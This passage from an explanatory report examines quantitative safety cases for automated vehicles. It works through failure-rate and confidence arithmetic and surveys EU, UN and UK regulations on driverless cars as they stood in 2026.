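A numerical example shows why the fifth of these matters. Suppose that a car violates its envelope at most once in a million hours within its operating conditions, which exclude thick fog. If it spends one hour in 10,000 in thick fog without detecting it, and violates its envelope there once in 20 hours, the fog adds $5 \times 10^{-6}$ violations per hour, five times the limit claimed for the operating conditions. A claim about the car's whole use therefore also needs a limit on undetected departures from those conditions.

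ISCaP has a practical advantage for the last premise. When a developer retrains the detector, the structure of the argument and the frequencies of the vulnerable situations stay the same. Only the single-frame error rates need recalculating, and the limits higher in the argument follow automatically from them. The developer still needs fresh test frames, because reused ones are weaker evidence.

Changes elsewhere in the car can weaken the safety case more than changes to the detector. If a new tracker dropped objects after four misses instead of nine, a crash would require nine missed frames instead of 14. The stated maximum probability for ordinary scenes would rise from about $10^{-5}$ to about $10^{-2}$ with the same detector, so a developer who retested only the detector would not find the problem.

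The template also needs a perception component whose output engineers can compare with the truth. End-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, may not produce a list of detected objects to check.

### Probability in the claim, confidence in the argument

A safety case can contain two different probabilities, one for how often the system fails and one for how far to trust the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are right 19 times in 20. That 95% measures how far to trust the forecast. Likewise, if a safety case claims with 95% confidence that a car will have at most $10^{-8}$ crashes per hour, the 95% describes the argument for that crash rate. This confidence is broader than the confidence level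 of a statistical test, because it also covers doubts about the proof, the list of hazards and the choice of data.

Barrett and colleagues study safety cases for general-purpose AI models, but their arithmetic applies to any argument whose parts must all be right. In a seven-part fragment of a safety case, they found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, and multiplying seven independent probabilities of 0.993 gives almost the same total doubt. They expect such high confidence to be very hard to achieve where it depends on judgement. The seven premises above would need the same confidence, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify 99.3% confidence that a list of hazards is complete. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might do better than one long chain.

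How much the remaining doubt matters depends on how bad the car could be if the argument is wrong. Suppose that an assessor has 95% confidence in a limit of $10^{-8}$ crashes per hour, and that road data rule out anything above $10^{-5}$. The expected rate is then at most

$$0.95 \times 10^{-8} + 0.05 \times 10^{-5} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour},$$

which is about 50 times the claimed limit. Tightening the claim to $10^{-9}$ would hardly change the result. Raising the confidence to 99% would reduce it to $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$, and so would a fivefold improvement in what the road data rule out. A developer in this position should stop refining the small number and work on the doubts.

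### What standards and regulators ask for

Two voluntary standards cover most of this subject. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a working camera failing to pick out a pedestrian. It has developers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, choose a criterion for acceptable risk, and derive testing targets from that criterion. UL 4600 lists the topics that a safety case should address. Neither standard sets a maximum crash rate for all vehicles.

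The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles and requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria. A footnote suggests that a criterion of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered" for bringing such vehicles to market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

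The indicative rate is 100 times Mobileye's target of $10^{-9}$ deaths per hour, and a little under a third of the American rate of $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ for human driving. Showing directly, at 95% confidence, that a system meets it would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. In a safety case, the rate could serve as a budget. If one in ten of the crashes in the stopped-vehicle example were fatal, that pattern would cause $10^{-9}$ deaths per hour, so a hundred such patterns would use up the budget.

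Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, stress that the figure is only an example. Their guidance, from the Commission's research centre, recommends comparing similar services, such as a robotaxi and a taxi on the same kinds of road. It warns that people involved in fatal accidents are not representative of competent and careful drivers, so a manufacturer may need a stricter threshold than one based on the raw data. Where data are lacking, it accepts expert judgement. Two manufacturers could therefore comply with the same law using very different numbers, or without using a number at all.

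*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the footnote. It mainly concerns automated valet parking and prepares for vehicles with this function to be approved in unlimited numbers. Vehicles must stay at or below 30 km/h while parking themselves, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests.

The 2022 regulation also contains something close to a deterministic envelope. If another vehicle cuts in at a closing speed of 60 km/h, an automated car with seated and belted passengers must avoid a collision whenever the time-to-collision is above 1.64 s, provided the other vehicle was visible beforehand. This threshold allows for a short delay followed by braking at 6 m/s². The requirement applies in all environmental conditions, although no ordinary car can brake at 6 m/s² on ice. As with RSS, testers can check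 compliance exactly, but the rule sets no permitted failure rate.

The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety, objected to letting manufacturers choose the criteria. In its feedback on the draft, it argued that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers should show that they meet them. This would make claims easier to compare and stop a company from picking the measure that makes its car look safest. But a single number for every vehicle would have to cover both a parking system and a motorway lorry, and the same hourly rate means very different things for each.

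The United Nations moved further towards safety cases on 24 June 2026, when its forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules prescribe no fixed test procedures (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, found no quantitative performance requirements either. The draft did require that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". A single collision would violate this requirement if it were taken literally, so the manufacturer's safety case has to show instead that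 the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

One of the two UN texts, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object, so the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Each country can decide whether to write the other, a global technical regulation, into its own law.

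Britain uses almost the same comparison. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, again with no figure given. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which is proposed guidance for the UN rules, would have manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would achieve, but it doesn't recommend one method over another.

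In October 2026 the European Commission presented the UN working group with a study, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, of possible warning signs in recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.88 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, compared with 0.83 for time-to-collision. This supports monitoring following distances in service. However, the recordings can't be used to estimate how often a short distance ends in a crash, because they contain far more crashes than a random sample of driving would.

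### Should a safety case carry a number?

Numbers are useful largely because they expose what a safety claim depends on. If the claim had been only that the lidar detector "performs adequately in crowded scenes", nobody would have noticed that it depended on 67 frames. With numbers, an outsider can redo the calculation, find the weakest factor and work out how much more data it needs. Numbers also let a developer compare hazards. If one pattern contributes 90% of the limit, halving another's contribution achieves little. A numerical claim can also be proved wrong, which is hard to do with "no unreasonable risk" because almost any safety record is compatible with it.

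Critics can fairly call the stated maximum falsely precise. The case study reports a limit of $2.20 \times 10^{-7}$ to three digits, yet calculating one interval differently multiplies the limit by 16, and a few unusual cars could change it nearly as much. The remedy is to round heavily and report how much the result changes with each main assumption. Dropping the number would leave the same uncertainty and make it harder to find. There is still a danger that a manager who sees a figure below the target will stop asking questions, which is a good reason to print the confidence in the argument next to the figure.

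Unknown hazards are the more serious objection, because a calculation covers only what somebody thought to include. A verbal safety case has the same gaps, but a small number can make them easier to forget. The best answer is to estimate the risk from unknown hazards from experience. If a fleet drives ten million hours without meeting a new kind of dangerous error, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour on the rate of such encounters, as long as the roads and the software stay much the same. If the safety case also lists twenty known error patterns at $10^{-8}$ per hour each, unknown hazards account for more than half of the total limit.

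Waymo's record suggests that even this is optimistic. After an estimated 13.6 million hours of driving, the company was still filing recalls for new kinds of failure. A developer with a similar record would have to use a larger residual term, and could lower it only as it discovered new kinds of failure less often.
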